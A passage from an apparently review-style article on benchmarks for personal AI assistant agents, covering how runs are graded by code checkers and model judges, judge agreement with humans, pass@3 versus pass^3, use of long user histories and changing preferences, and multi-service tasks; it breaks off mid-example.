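An unsolvable task lowers every model's score, while a faulty checker can raise or lower scores. MyPCBench probably has few unsolvable tasks, because people ran each one on the live machine. Its grades seem less certain. Jang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully solved 39.1% of the tasks, but Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking from July, gives 50.5%. Both list the same average number of steps, 45.8. Claude Opus 4.6 also has different scores, 55.4% in the paper and 58.2% on the leaderboard, but the same average of 46.5 steps. This suggests that the same runs received different grades, although the leaderboard gives no explanation. If so, at least 21 of Sonnet's 184 runs were graded as successes in one source and failures in the other.

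Claw-Anything's trial with a strong agent shows that there is at least one way to complete the task and that the checker accepts it. It can't show that the checker would accept a different correct answer or reject a wrong one. Testing the checkers on answers with deliberate mistakes would help show whether they reject wrong answers.

A further risk is that the model that writes Claw-Anything's checkers can't detect when a noise event has accidentally made a second answer reasonable, because it receives only the information created for the task. Claw-Anything presents this noise-free input as a strength, since it identifies exactly which records matter and contains no distractions. The automatic filter takes the environment into account, so it may catch some of these cases.

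In ShellBench's dinner task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, Kesar Kitchen, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the required sources. The request asks for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", and to pass, the note has to name five: the group chat, Zainab's travel calendar, the receipts from earlier dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. A sensible assistant might name only the booking and the receipts. Under this rubric, which two senior reviewers accepted, that assistant fails, as does one that sends the party of four to the wrong restaurant, Marlowe Bistro.

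## How success is decided and what the scores are

A benchmark can use a code-based checker, a language model judge or both to decide whether a run succeeded. A checker always gives the same verdict on the same run, but it can only test for what its author could express in code. A judge can assess responses such as a dinner recommendation much as a person would, but it can make mistakes and may give a different verdict if it assesses the same run again.

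### Where checkers go wrong

Checkers suit tasks that should make one specific change in the accounts, such as the $100 payment to Pam. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, uses the same kind of database comparison as WorkBench. Checkers are also practical to use on a large scale. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLang Lab describe training a model on about 40,000 tasks that programs can verify. Each program checks the state of the computer after the run and gives a reward between 0 and 1, regardless of the steps the model took.

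Written answers are harder to check. Suppose a user asks what he spent on taxis in March, and the answer is $142.50. A checker that searches the reply for "142.50" would reject the correct reply "a hundred and forty-two dollars and fifty cents" and accept the wrong reply "I first thought it was $142.50, but it was $118". Koc and colleagues think text matching is often too brittle for open-ended answers, and only ten of ShellBench's 100 tasks rely on code tests.

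A checker can also be wrong because its author had only one solution in mind. If Michael wants dinner with Jim "one evening next week" and the checker looks for Tuesday, an agent that books Wednesday fails, even if both evenings are free. The Qwen team tried to catch such problems by comparing tasks with reference outcomes and trial runs, then removing tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or hard to verify. This helps, but a trial run exposes an alternative solution only if the trial agent tries it.

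### What the judge gets to see

Grading one model on MyPCBench takes 1,191 calls to the judge, one for each criterion, and each call includes the full list of actions and up to 100 screenshots. That is probably why Jang and colleagues chose a lightweight judge, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A judge that sees an agent's steps can fail it for the method it used. In one MyPCBench task, a Claude model looked up three projects in SprintBoard, the benchmark's imitation of the project tracker Jira, by sending commands to the application instead of opening its pages. The judge acknowledged that the agent had investigated SprintBoard throughout, but failed it because it never opened the projects on screen. The failure was fair if Michael wanted the pages open in front of him, but he might not care if he only wanted to know how the projects were going.

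ShellBench's judge is an agent, GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort. For 86 of the 90 tasks with rubrics, it grades the final workspace by opening the files that the tested agent created or changed. For the other four, it grades an answer saved inside an application. It isn't given the reference answer. A run with no failed criteria still doesn't pass if the judge rates one ambiguous, but this happened in only eleven of 53,100 runs. A judge like this would not penalise the SprintBoard shortcut or detect a skipped contact check in the Pam errand.

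Claw-Anything scores agents using fixed rules and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model also appears in the results, so it graded its own work, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in ShellBench. A judge could be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. Koc and colleagues mention combining judges from different model families as an alternative, which seems sensible.

### From criteria to a pass

Once the judge has ruled on each criterion, the benchmark has to turn those verdicts into a score. In MyPCBench, each task has between 3 and 13 criteria, with 6.5 on average. Let $s_{i,r}$ be 1 if the run at task $i$ meets criterion $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight $w_{i,r}$, and the weights within a task add up to 1. The score for one task is

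$$s_i = \sum_{r} w_{i,r}\, s_{i,r}.$$

Over $T$ tasks, the two main measures are

$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i, \qquad \text{perfect rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[s_i = 1].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[s_i = 1]$ equals 1 when the run meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the Pam errand had four criteria: checking the contact list (weight 0.2), paying the right person (0.3), sending the right amount (0.3) and adding a memo (0.2). A run that missed only the memo would add 0.8 to the sum for the rubric score and 0 to the sum for the perfect rate.

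An agent's rubric score can be much higher than its perfect rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rubric score of 81.8% and a perfect rate of 55.4%. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online work, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.4 on the rubrics for 25 sampled tasks but passed only 32.0% of them. Somebody who saw only the rubric score might wrongly think that this agent was nearly ready to work alone.

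ShellBench also requires every criterion, which its designers call all-or-nothing grading. If an agent meets each criterion with probability $p$, and the criteria are independent, it passes a task with $n$ criteria with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, this gives

$$0.95^{8} \approx 0.66, \qquad 0.95^{13} \approx 0.51.$$

ShellBench's rubrics have 5 to 13 criteria, with a mean of eight. An agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time would therefore fail about a third of tasks with eight criteria and about half of those with 13. To pass 90% of tasks with eight criteria, it would have to meet each criterion 98.7% of the time.

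Real criteria are not independent, though, and failures in the MyPCBench results must cluster in certain tasks. If Opus 4.6 had met each criterion independently 81.8% of the time, it would have completed only about 27% of tasks with 6.5 criteria, but it completed 55.4%. For GPT-5.5, with a rubric score of 54.1%, the same rough calculation predicts 2%, but its perfect rate was 29.3%.

Jang and colleagues found some of the reasons for this. Of the 884 failed criteria they classified, 677 failed because the agent stopped too early or never opened a required application, and either mistake can cause several criteria to fail at once. For a given rubric score, this clustering raises the perfect rate because the failures fall in fewer tasks, although Jang and colleagues present it as a reason the perfect rate falls faster than the rubric score.

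In *Claw-Anything*, by contrast, a correct outcome is enough to pass, and an incorrect one leaves the score far below the pass mark, however good the intermediate steps were. The designers chose this rule because months of records contain many clues that lead to the same answer. A checker that required the agent to read one particular email would fail an agent that found the same fact in the calendar. But an agent can also pass by luck. An agent that has read nothing has a decent chance of choosing correctly between confirming a delivery and postponing it, unless the checker also requires the reason.

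The steps still count towards Claw-Anything's average score, which makes that average hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.65 and passed 34.5% of its attempts. Even if every pass had earned a full 1, its failed attempts would still have averaged about 0.47. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.50, which looks fairly close to GPT-5.5's 0.65, but it passed only 9.8% of its attempts.

To pass *ClawTrack* (2026), a run must reach separate thresholds for its result and its process. Qwen-3.6-Plus had an average result score of 0.752 but passed only 47.4% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Across benchmarks, a "pass" can mean meeting every criterion, getting the outcome right, or getting the outcome right in an acceptable way.

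### 522 right answers and 152 passes

ShellBench's dinner task is a good test of whether all-or-nothing grading measures something users care about. The agent had to choose a restaurant that fit the group's budget, Zainab's schedule and her friends' allergies. Zainab leaves Shoreditch, in east London, at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45. Priya can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and Nathan can't eat sesame. The right choice was Kesar Kitchen, where the table is for 7:15 and a £20 voucher keeps the bill near the usual amount. The nearer branch of Baan Thai uses shrimp paste in its curries.

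The note has to meet nine criteria. Four concern correctness: it must recommend Kesar Kitchen concisely, rule out the alternatives, name the records that settled the budget and timing, and treat the allergies as firm limits. The other five concern safety. For example, the note must not repeat a friend's private message.

ShellBench has 531 attempts at this task, nine from each pairing of model and harness. They break down like this:

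| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Met all nine criteria | 152 |
| Failed only on naming sources | 331 |
| Chose the right restaurant but failed in some other way | 39 |
| Did not choose the right restaurant | 9 |

The pass rate is 28.6%. Without the criterion on sources, it would have been 91%.

One reading is that the agents did not meet a necessary standard of evidence. Zainab asks for the exact files behind the decision. Her folders contain outdated pages, so a recommendation without sources could easily be based on one. Sources would let her check it in a minute instead of searching the 180 files herself. Koc favours this reading, arguing that finding information, reasoning about it and keeping it in the final answer are separate capabilities, and that agents often lose the evidence at the end.

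The criterion may instead be mostly a formatting demand. The note must identify five records by filename, title, subject line or record number. Giving the restaurant, time and party size doesn't count as citing the booking confirmation, even if only one booking matches. Nothing in the request indicates that there are five decisive records. GPT-6.1 Sol failed only the sources criterion in eight of nine attempts with the Codex harness, but in only one of nine with OpenClaw. Because the model is the same, this looks more like a difference in reporting habits than in understanding of the evidence.

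A note that names no files should fail because it ignores part of the request, but failing a note that names three of the five is much harder to defend. In the failed run that Koc and colleagues print, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two required sources, which users would consider a less serious mistake than sending them to a closed restaurant.

In ShellBench, 87 criteria across 77 tasks require the answer to name its sources. Koc and colleagues regraded the results without these criteria, and GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, so about a fifth of its failures were due only to missing source names. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 3.1 points and Muse Wonder Full gained 12.3, which cut Gemini's lead over Muse from 11.3 points to 2.1. When they also removed the criteria about outdated information, Astra reached 74.7%. The order of the twelve models hardly changed, so ShellBench's ranking is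 more trustworthy than its percentages or the gaps between models.

### How often the judge is wrong

Koc and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with people's. Annotators graded 290 individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 278 of these received a usable human label, either the majority view or the only one available. The judge agreed with the human label on 250 of the 278, or 89.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

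The judge was more reliable when it passed a criterion than when it failed one. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 failures (80%). ShellBench's scores could be too low or too high, depending on how common passes are in the full results. They are probably more common there than in this sample, because the researchers sampled according to the judge's verdict. If nine in ten verdicts in the full results are passes, then 1,000 verdicts would include about 55 wrong passes and only 20 wrong failures.

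Errors on single criteria add up under all-or-nothing grading. If people confirm each pass 94% of the time and the errors are independent, they would confirm all eight passes in a typical successful run only about 61% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since mistakes are likely to concentrate in vaguely worded criteria, but it is unknown because Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole runs.

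*UniClawBench* (2026), another benchmark for OpenClaw-style agents, did make this comparison. Three experts graded each of 50 complete runs, and the automatic verdict matched their majority vote 92.0% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only 50 runs the real rate could plausibly be between 81% and 97%, and the grading system was different.

Judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same submission. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. A borderline run in ShellBench can therefore pass or fail by chance.

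The evidence for MyPCBench's judge is less direct. Jang and colleagues rely on an earlier check of the same grading method in Odysseys, a web benchmark that some of them also built. Two Claude models have higher scores on the MyPCBench leaderboard than in the paper, despite identical step counts. GPT-5.5's score rose even more, from 29.3% to 45.1%, but its average number of steps also changed, so the leaderboard probably reflects new runs as well as new grades.

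### Three attempts at the same task

A single pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that does half the tasks every time from one that does every task half the time. Pass@3 and pass^3 help to separate them. If an agent has probability $p_i$ of passing task $i$, the expected values over $T$ tasks are

$$\text{pass@3} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^3\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 3} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^3.$$

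*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses the term "coverage" for the kind of measure on the left and "consistency" for the kind on the right. *CoworkEnv* (2026), a paper on training agents for long office tasks, notes that τ-bench also measures reliability by requiring success in repeated trials.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts on ShellBench. If every task had given it exactly that chance, pass@3 would have been $1 - 0.375^3$, or about 95%, and pass^3 would have been $0.625^3$, or about 24%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%. Together with the overall pass rate, they show how the groups of three attempts turned out:

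| Successes in three attempts | Expected if every task had a 62.5% chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Nearly three quarters of the groups were all successes or all failures, compared with the 30% expected if every task were equally hard. So Astra reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others, and its results vary on only a fairly small group. The same figures imply that another attempt at the same task under the same settings succeeds about 86% of the time after one success but only about 23% of the time after one failure, so retrying a failed task usually doesn't help.

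The middle group may be even smaller than it looks. The judge graded each run only once, and Koc acknowledges that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge.

GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern on Claw-Anything. If all tasks were equally hard, its pass@1 of 34.5% would give a pass@3 of 72% and a pass^3 of 4%. The observed values were 53.5% and 20.0%.

The two measures can also rank models differently. In ClawTrack's tasks without images or video, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best pass@3, at 76.4%, but Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on pass^3, with 51.1%. Pass@3 matters to a person who will choose among several drafts. Pass^3 is the better guide for an assistant that sends payments and emails unsupervised, because a successful second attempt doesn't recover money that the first one sent to the wrong person.

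An agent can become much more consistent without a similar gain in the number of tasks it can do at all. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* tests a method that turns an agent's mistakes into lasting lessons. On Claw-Eval's 161 general errands, the method raised pass@3 (at least one of three attempts succeeds) from 73.9% to 80.7% and pass^3 (all three succeed) from 51.6% to 64.6%. Much of the gain in pass^3 therefore came from tasks the agent could already do some of the time.

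### The scores

These are the leading results on the three benchmarks with the richest user data:

| Benchmark and date | Leading model | Single attempts passed | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Anything, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 53.5% | 20.0% |
| MyPCBench paper, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | – | – |
| MyPCBench leaderboard, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.0% | – | – |
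| ShellBench, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

On Claw-Anything, Claude Opus 4.7 (31.8%) and the open-weight GLM-5.1 (31.7%) came close to GPT-5.5 (34.5%). Training Qwen3.5-27B on 1,500 successful runs from similar simulated environments raised its pass rate from 9.8% to 33.5%. The training personas were different from the test personas, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers, but it had practised on the same kinds of task. These scores show what models could do in spring 2026. Newer models may do much better, but there don't seem to be any published results for them.

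Yutori's copy of the MyPCBench leaderboard from 15 July includes later scores. Claude Opus 4.8 is first with 114 of 184 tasks completed, followed by Qwen-CUA with 108, Claude Opus 4.6 with 107 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 102. The scores for Opus 4.8 and Qwen-CUA come from the Qwen team, which allowed 200 turns instead of 100 and gave the models no shell. Opus 4.8 completed only seven more tasks than Opus 4.6, and under different conditions, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's models improved between the two versions.

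The ShellBench results are the most recent and cover the most models. Koc and colleagues ran all twelve models between 7 and 20 November 2026, with three attempts at each task for every combination of harness and reasoning effort. The figures below are averaged over the harnesses and, except in the third column, over the three effort levels.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@1 at highest effort | pass@1 without source criteria |
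|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 63.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 45.8 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 44.8 | 56.3 | 61.8 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 26.0 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7 | 21.3 | 42.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 54.1 |
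| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9 | 18.5 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 | 21.0 | 31.9 |

The top three models are within 1.1 points of each other, which is best treated as a tie because the score for a single pairing of model and harness typically varied by about two points between rounds of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 also swap places if the source criteria don't count.

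The leading models differ much more in cost than in pass rate. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra used about $1.10 of tokens per attempt on average, compared with $0.83 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A hundred attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more than with Sol and produce roughly one extra pass.

Averaging over effort levels puts some models at a disadvantage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest effort and 48.9% at its highest, where it beat Muse Wonder Full, even though Muse's overall average was almost ten points higher than Sonnet's. Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly worse with more effort. For someone choosing a model for their own assistant, the score at the effort level they plan to use is more useful than the average.

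The scores of 34.5% on Claw-Anything in May and 62.5% on ShellBench in November don't show how much agents improved over those six months. No model with published ShellBench results also has published results on Claw-Anything or MyPCBench. The pass rules also differ, since Claw-Anything requires only the right outcome, while ShellBench requires an agent to meet every criterion. Measuring the progress would require running GPT-5.5 on ShellBench or GPT-6 Astra on Claw-Anything.

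## Months of user history

Some errands depend on a user's past as well as the current state of their mailbox or calendar. History can reveal a habit that no single record shows, such as how much Michael Scott usually tips. It can also show that a preference has changed. If someone ordered meat for a year but has ordered only vegetarian meals for the past two months, the most common dish in their order history is the wrong one to order tonight. Plans can change too, as when an email proposes dinner on Tuesday and a later chat message moves it to Thursday. Both messages stay in the accounts, so the agent has to work out which plan still holds.

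The reason for a past decision is often the hardest thing to recover from current records. Suppose a user cancelled a hotel booking in May and now wants the agent to book a room in the same city. The booking site shows the cancellation but not the reason. An event log might show that he read several complaints about noise just before cancelling, in which case the agent should avoid that hotel. If the log instead shows that he moved the whole trip by a week, the same hotel is probably a good choice.

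### History in the prompt and history in the accounts

Some benchmarks give the agent the user's history as text before it starts. Others leave the history in files and accounts, so the agent has to work out that it needs the history and where to find it. *Claw-Anything* is in between. The agent's standing instructions give the locations of the log files, including one for calendar activity, but the agent has to open them itself.

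MyPCBench leaves everything in the accounts. On its 11 tasks about habits, such as the question about tips, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 45%, according to Jang and colleagues. Each task was run once, so Opus solved nine and GPT-5.5 solved five, which is weak evidence that Opus is better at spotting habits. Both models did better on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, although the paper lists this category among the hardest. Opus solved only 54% of the 13 tasks that require looking up a single stored fact, such as Michael's airline loyalty tier. Looking up a fact should be easier than inferring a habit, so the difference may just come from the small number of tasks.

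*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the history directly. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and receives a text list of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery. The 130 requests deliberately leave out details, as in "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can infer the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask a simulated user about the time and the number of guests.

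Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required operations, such as making a reservation, but fully completed only 47.7% of the tasks. It got 76.3% of the details that could be inferred from the history right. Most of the misses were probably real mistakes, because human reviewers had checked that the history supported a clear answer for each of these details. The agent did worse on details that only the user knew and that a longer history wouldn't reveal, such as how many people are coming to dinner tomorrow. It got 51.3% of these right and asked about only 44% of them.

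Most of these histories are invented, but the three collections of personal files in *HippoCamp* (2026) draw on the computers of real people, whom the researchers selected from more than 100 interview participants.

### Removing the log and making it longer

*Claw-Anything* reports two experiments on its event log. In one, pass@1 fell from 21.0% to 0.0% when the designers removed the log. According to the paper, many of the tasks in this experiment depend on information that only the log contains.

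The drop therefore shows little more than that the tasks need the information. If the log is the only record of why the user cancelled the hotel, no agent can succeed without it. Even a perfect agent's score would have fallen from 100% to zero. The experiment can't show how well agents use history, or how many everyday errands require it.

Agents without the log apparently couldn't pass by guessing. *AdaptArena* (2026) contains 480 web tasks that each depend on the user's preferences. In a similar check, done by hand, reviewers confirmed that each task was ambiguous without the user's history and solvable with it.

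*Claw-Anything* doesn't name the model in this experiment or give the number of tasks, and the zero is hard to interpret without that number. If the agent made only 30 attempts without the log, it could have failed every time even with a true success rate of nearly 10%. With 300 attempts, the true rate would almost certainly be about 1% or less. The 21.0% success rate is more informative about ability, since it means that about four in five attempts failed even with the log.

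The other experiment tests more directly whether long histories are difficult. The designers varied how much of the log the agent could see, and the average score fell as the agent saw more of it. If the shorter logs already contained the necessary information, the agents must have done worse because they had more to search, more similar entries to confuse, or more text to keep track of.

The paper again omits the model and the number of tasks, and it doesn't specify whether the tasks and decisive entries stayed the same at every length. The result is also an average score, not a pass rate, so it doesn't show how many more tasks failed. A cleaner test would keep the tasks and decisive entries fixed and add only routine activity. The experiment that raised the proportion of noise events comes closer to this, and success rates fell there too.

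### Details from earlier conversations

An assistant's own conversations with the user are another kind of history. *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can use these conversations in office work. Its 602 tasks, 300 reworked from OfficeBench and 302 new, involve Word, Excel, PDF files, email and a calendar. For each task, language models wrote a conversation between a user and an assistant that runs over at least five days and includes some small talk. The final request gives the general goal, while the file names and instructions are scattered through the earlier conversation. In one failed run, the agent overlooked a mention of the training manual it was supposed to read.

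OpenAI's o3 had the best results, completing 56.2% of the reworked tasks and 61.3% of the new ones. GPT-5 completed 54.0% and 56.0%. People completed 91.4% of a sample of the new tasks, so most of them are feasible. Newer models would probably do better. The conversations average only about 3,500 tokens in the reworked tasks and 5,200 in the new ones. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.) The agents were given the whole conversation and still missed instructions, so this can happen even when a user's history is short.

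Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, simulate the user's life as well as the conversations. Their simulator follows a person through a series of times and places, along with the weather. At some of these points, a language model suggests what might plausibly be happening to that person, and the simulator retrieves nine things they might want help with. It removes any that don't fit the situation, ranks the rest and draws one at random. The probability of choosing intention $I_i$, which has rank $r_i$, is

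$$P(I_i) = \frac{e^{-r_i}}{\sum_k e^{-r_k}}.$$

If all nine candidates remain, the simulated person picks the most natural one 63% of the time and the second most natural 23% of the time. The benchmark has 120 users with ten events each, or 1,200 scenarios. The assistants only talk to the user and don't operate any accounts.

LifeSim mainly distinguishes between explicit needs, which the user states, and implicit ones, which the assistant has to infer. In a made-up example, a user asks for ideas for Saturday (explicit) but doesn't mention that they would hate anything crowded (implicit). GPT-5 scored 76.9 out of 100 for meeting explicit needs and 48.9 for implicit ones. But these scores come from single conversations with no earlier history, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure how well GPT-5 handles long histories.

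In a separate test that does include history, the user reveals some preferences in the first conversation, and the assistant has to apply them in the last one, up to ten events later. As the history grew to more than 14,000 tokens, scores for explicit needs stayed steady but scores for implicit needs fell. This fits the Claw-Anything result, though the histories here are much shorter. It also suggests that a longer history lowers scores most when the current request doesn't hint at what to look for.

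### Preferences that change

Only ten of the iPrefBench tasks involve a preference that has changed over time. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes on a much larger scale, with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, but the models it tests choose between replies and don't take actions. Each user has a six-month conversation history averaging about 163,000 tokens, the length of a 400-page book.

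In September, one of these users likes to be encouraged with stories. Over the autumn, his life changes in several ways, including a restaurant fire and a national heritage award, and the program that generates the history changes his preference to step-by-step plans. In December, he is nervous about a radio debate and asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt". The model has to choose from five replies. The correct one gives three steps for the next day. Another describes an inspiring scene, which would have suited him in September.

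The conversation about a life event usually doesn't state the new preference, though later conversations sometimes reveal it. The old preference is usually one of the four wrong options. If a model spread its mistakes evenly across those options, it would choose the old preference in 25% of them.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main experiment, with 52.8% correct, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores can be that low because the benchmark includes only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the full history. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. On average, 29.2% of the wrong answers gave the old preference.

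The models were nearly as bad at identifying preferences that had stayed the same as ones that had changed, so most of the difficulty is in working out any preference from a long history.

Three language models generated the histories and questions, and the 29.2% figure combines results that differ widely between them. On o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the total, 38.2% of errors returned the old preference, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two generators. Those two lower figures are about what evenly spread errors would produce, so the tendency to return to old preferences may depend partly on how o3 writes its conversations and answer options. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences is more reliable evidence, since it was between 2.5 and 2.9 points for all three generators.

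Some of the intended answers are also doubtful, though most are reasonable. Three people saw the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the life event, then guessed the new preference. The majority chose the intended one on 52 of 60 questions.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after new experiences they had planned. Only 17.5% of these experiences were followed by large changes in several related preferences. A career change might have a bigger effect than these experiences, but an assistant that assumed a user's tastes had changed after every event would usually be wrong. Asking the user would often be sensible, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow it.

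### Whether memory, search or longer context windows help

Developers have three main ways to give an agent access to a long history. They can use a model with a longer context window, so it can take in more text at once, add a search tool that picks out relevant passages, or add a memory system that writes notes and retrieves them later.

A longer context window doesn't solve the problem by itself. The best models in HorizonBench could read the whole history and still made many mistakes. To test whether irrelevant text caused these mistakes, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 of the questions. These conversations had a median length of 5,300 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

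| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the new preference | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Both models did better when the change was stated, but not when the irrelevant text was removed. These questions are therefore hard mainly because the models must infer the change, and even a perfect search tool wouldn't do that for them. Some of the remaining errors may come from unclear answer options, because the models could identify the preference behind a single reply only about 82% of the time. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon got more than twice as many answers right as GPT-6 Astra, so a better model may help more than any of these methods.

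Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with only the ten messages that best matched the question's keywords. This ordinary search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while choosing messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. In one example, a user becomes a chief executive and later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. Her promotion affects what kind of answer she wants, but the two conversations have few words in common.

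Search and summaries work better when the history states the necessary details outright, as in OdysseyBench. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 52.0% of the new tasks with the full conversation and 56.3% with selected summaries about a fifth as long. On the reworked tasks, the best summaries did about as well as the full conversation. But with only the five best-matching messages, GPT-4o completed 14.6% of the new tasks, probably because a single message makes little sense without the ones around it.

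*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches in agents that act. Its 701 tasks consist of linked sessions, in which the agent might buy a camera and later choose a compatible lens. The researchers ran the same small OpenAI model with its full history, with five memory systems and with four search methods. Its average success rate was 16% with the full history, 12% to 14% with the memory systems, and 17% to 20% with search.

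These averages weight five types of task equally, so the 20 physics problems count as much as the 270 travel plans, and the results for each type are more informative. In the 221 web research tasks, where the history averages more than 120,000 tokens, the model succeeded 6% of the time with its full history and up to 28% with search. All five memory systems also beat the full history on these tasks. In shopping and travel planning, the model almost never succeeded with any method. Memory and search therefore seem useful when the history is too long for the model to handle well, but they don't make up for weak planning. They also took longer. A session averaged 74 seconds with the full history and between 99 and 133 seconds with the memory systems.

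MemoryArena's histories record the agent's own work, so they have little of the clutter of a person's accounts. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tests web agents on users' browsing histories. Its own memory system, which turns the raw history into separate notes on facts and preferences, did better than other memory methods. Very long histories also require some kind of selection. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) includes some histories of more than 100 million tokens, about 600 times as long as an average history in HorizonBench.

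OpenClaw's memory system keeps dated daily notes and a file of lasting facts and preferences, and the agent can search both, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). In that paper's experiments, run in early 2026, the agents' memory from one session to the next was fairly unreliable. Test results for a memory system may also not carry over to a product like OpenClaw. *SubtleMemory* (2026) found that adding OpenClaw could change performance even with a comparable memory system and the same question, because OpenClaw places the retrieved notes among its own instructions.

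The most common failure in *Claw-Anything*, across all the models in its analysis, was that the agent found the relevant context but didn't take the right action. For instance, an agent might find the noise complaints that led the user to cancel a hotel booking, mention them in its summary, and then book the same hotel again.

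## Tasks that depend on several services at once

Many errands involve more than one account. Booking a hotel affects the card that pays for it, the calendar that should show the dates, and perhaps a friend who is coming along. Older benchmarks rarely tested this. *WindowsWorld* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of office work on Windows computers, reports that only 9.5% of the tasks in the phone benchmark AndroidWorld use more than one application. The share is 27.4% in OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, and 77.9% in WindowsWorld. In MyPCBench it is 68%.

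### Looking up, reconciling and updating

The simplest cross-service dependency is a lookup, in which the agent reads something in one service and uses it in another. *ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, gives the example "Text the person who emailed me last night." The agent has to find last night's email, look up the sender's number in the contacts and then write the text. If it picks the wrong email, it may text the wrong person even if it does every other step correctly.

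Some tasks require the agent to reconcile records from different services that seem to disagree. In one MyPCBench task, the user, Michael, has been telling people in direct messages that he earns $160,000, and he wants the agent to compare this figure with his tax form and paycheck deposits. An agent that opens only one of these sources will find a clear answer and see no sign of a discrepancy.

Updating means keeping the other services consistent after a change in one of them. If Michael drops his Jamaica trip, he has to cancel the flight, the hotel and the ride to the airport, and update his calendar. Some services update each other automatically. In MyPCBench, for instance, a food order adds a charge to the bank account and sends a confirmation email. The agent has to find out which updates it still needs to make. If it wrongly assumes that cancelling the flight also cancels the ride,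 the ride will stay booked.

*UniClawBench* describes coordination as preserving state, transferring information and verifying side effects across applications. In one of its examples, the agent starts with a PDF and has to create a record for it in the reference manager Zotero, export the citation, write a note in another application and save screenshots as proof. Permissions can also link services. *PAUSE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work across a user's services, found that even the best models had trouble with resources that could be accessed only after some condition was met.

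### Can Michael afford both trips?

Michael has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados about four weeks apart. He wants to know whether he can afford both, given his credit card balance, or is about to max out the card. A sound run might go like this:

1. The agent opens Cheskepdia and notes the price and dates of both hotel stays.
2. It opens Dinoco and notes the price of the flights.
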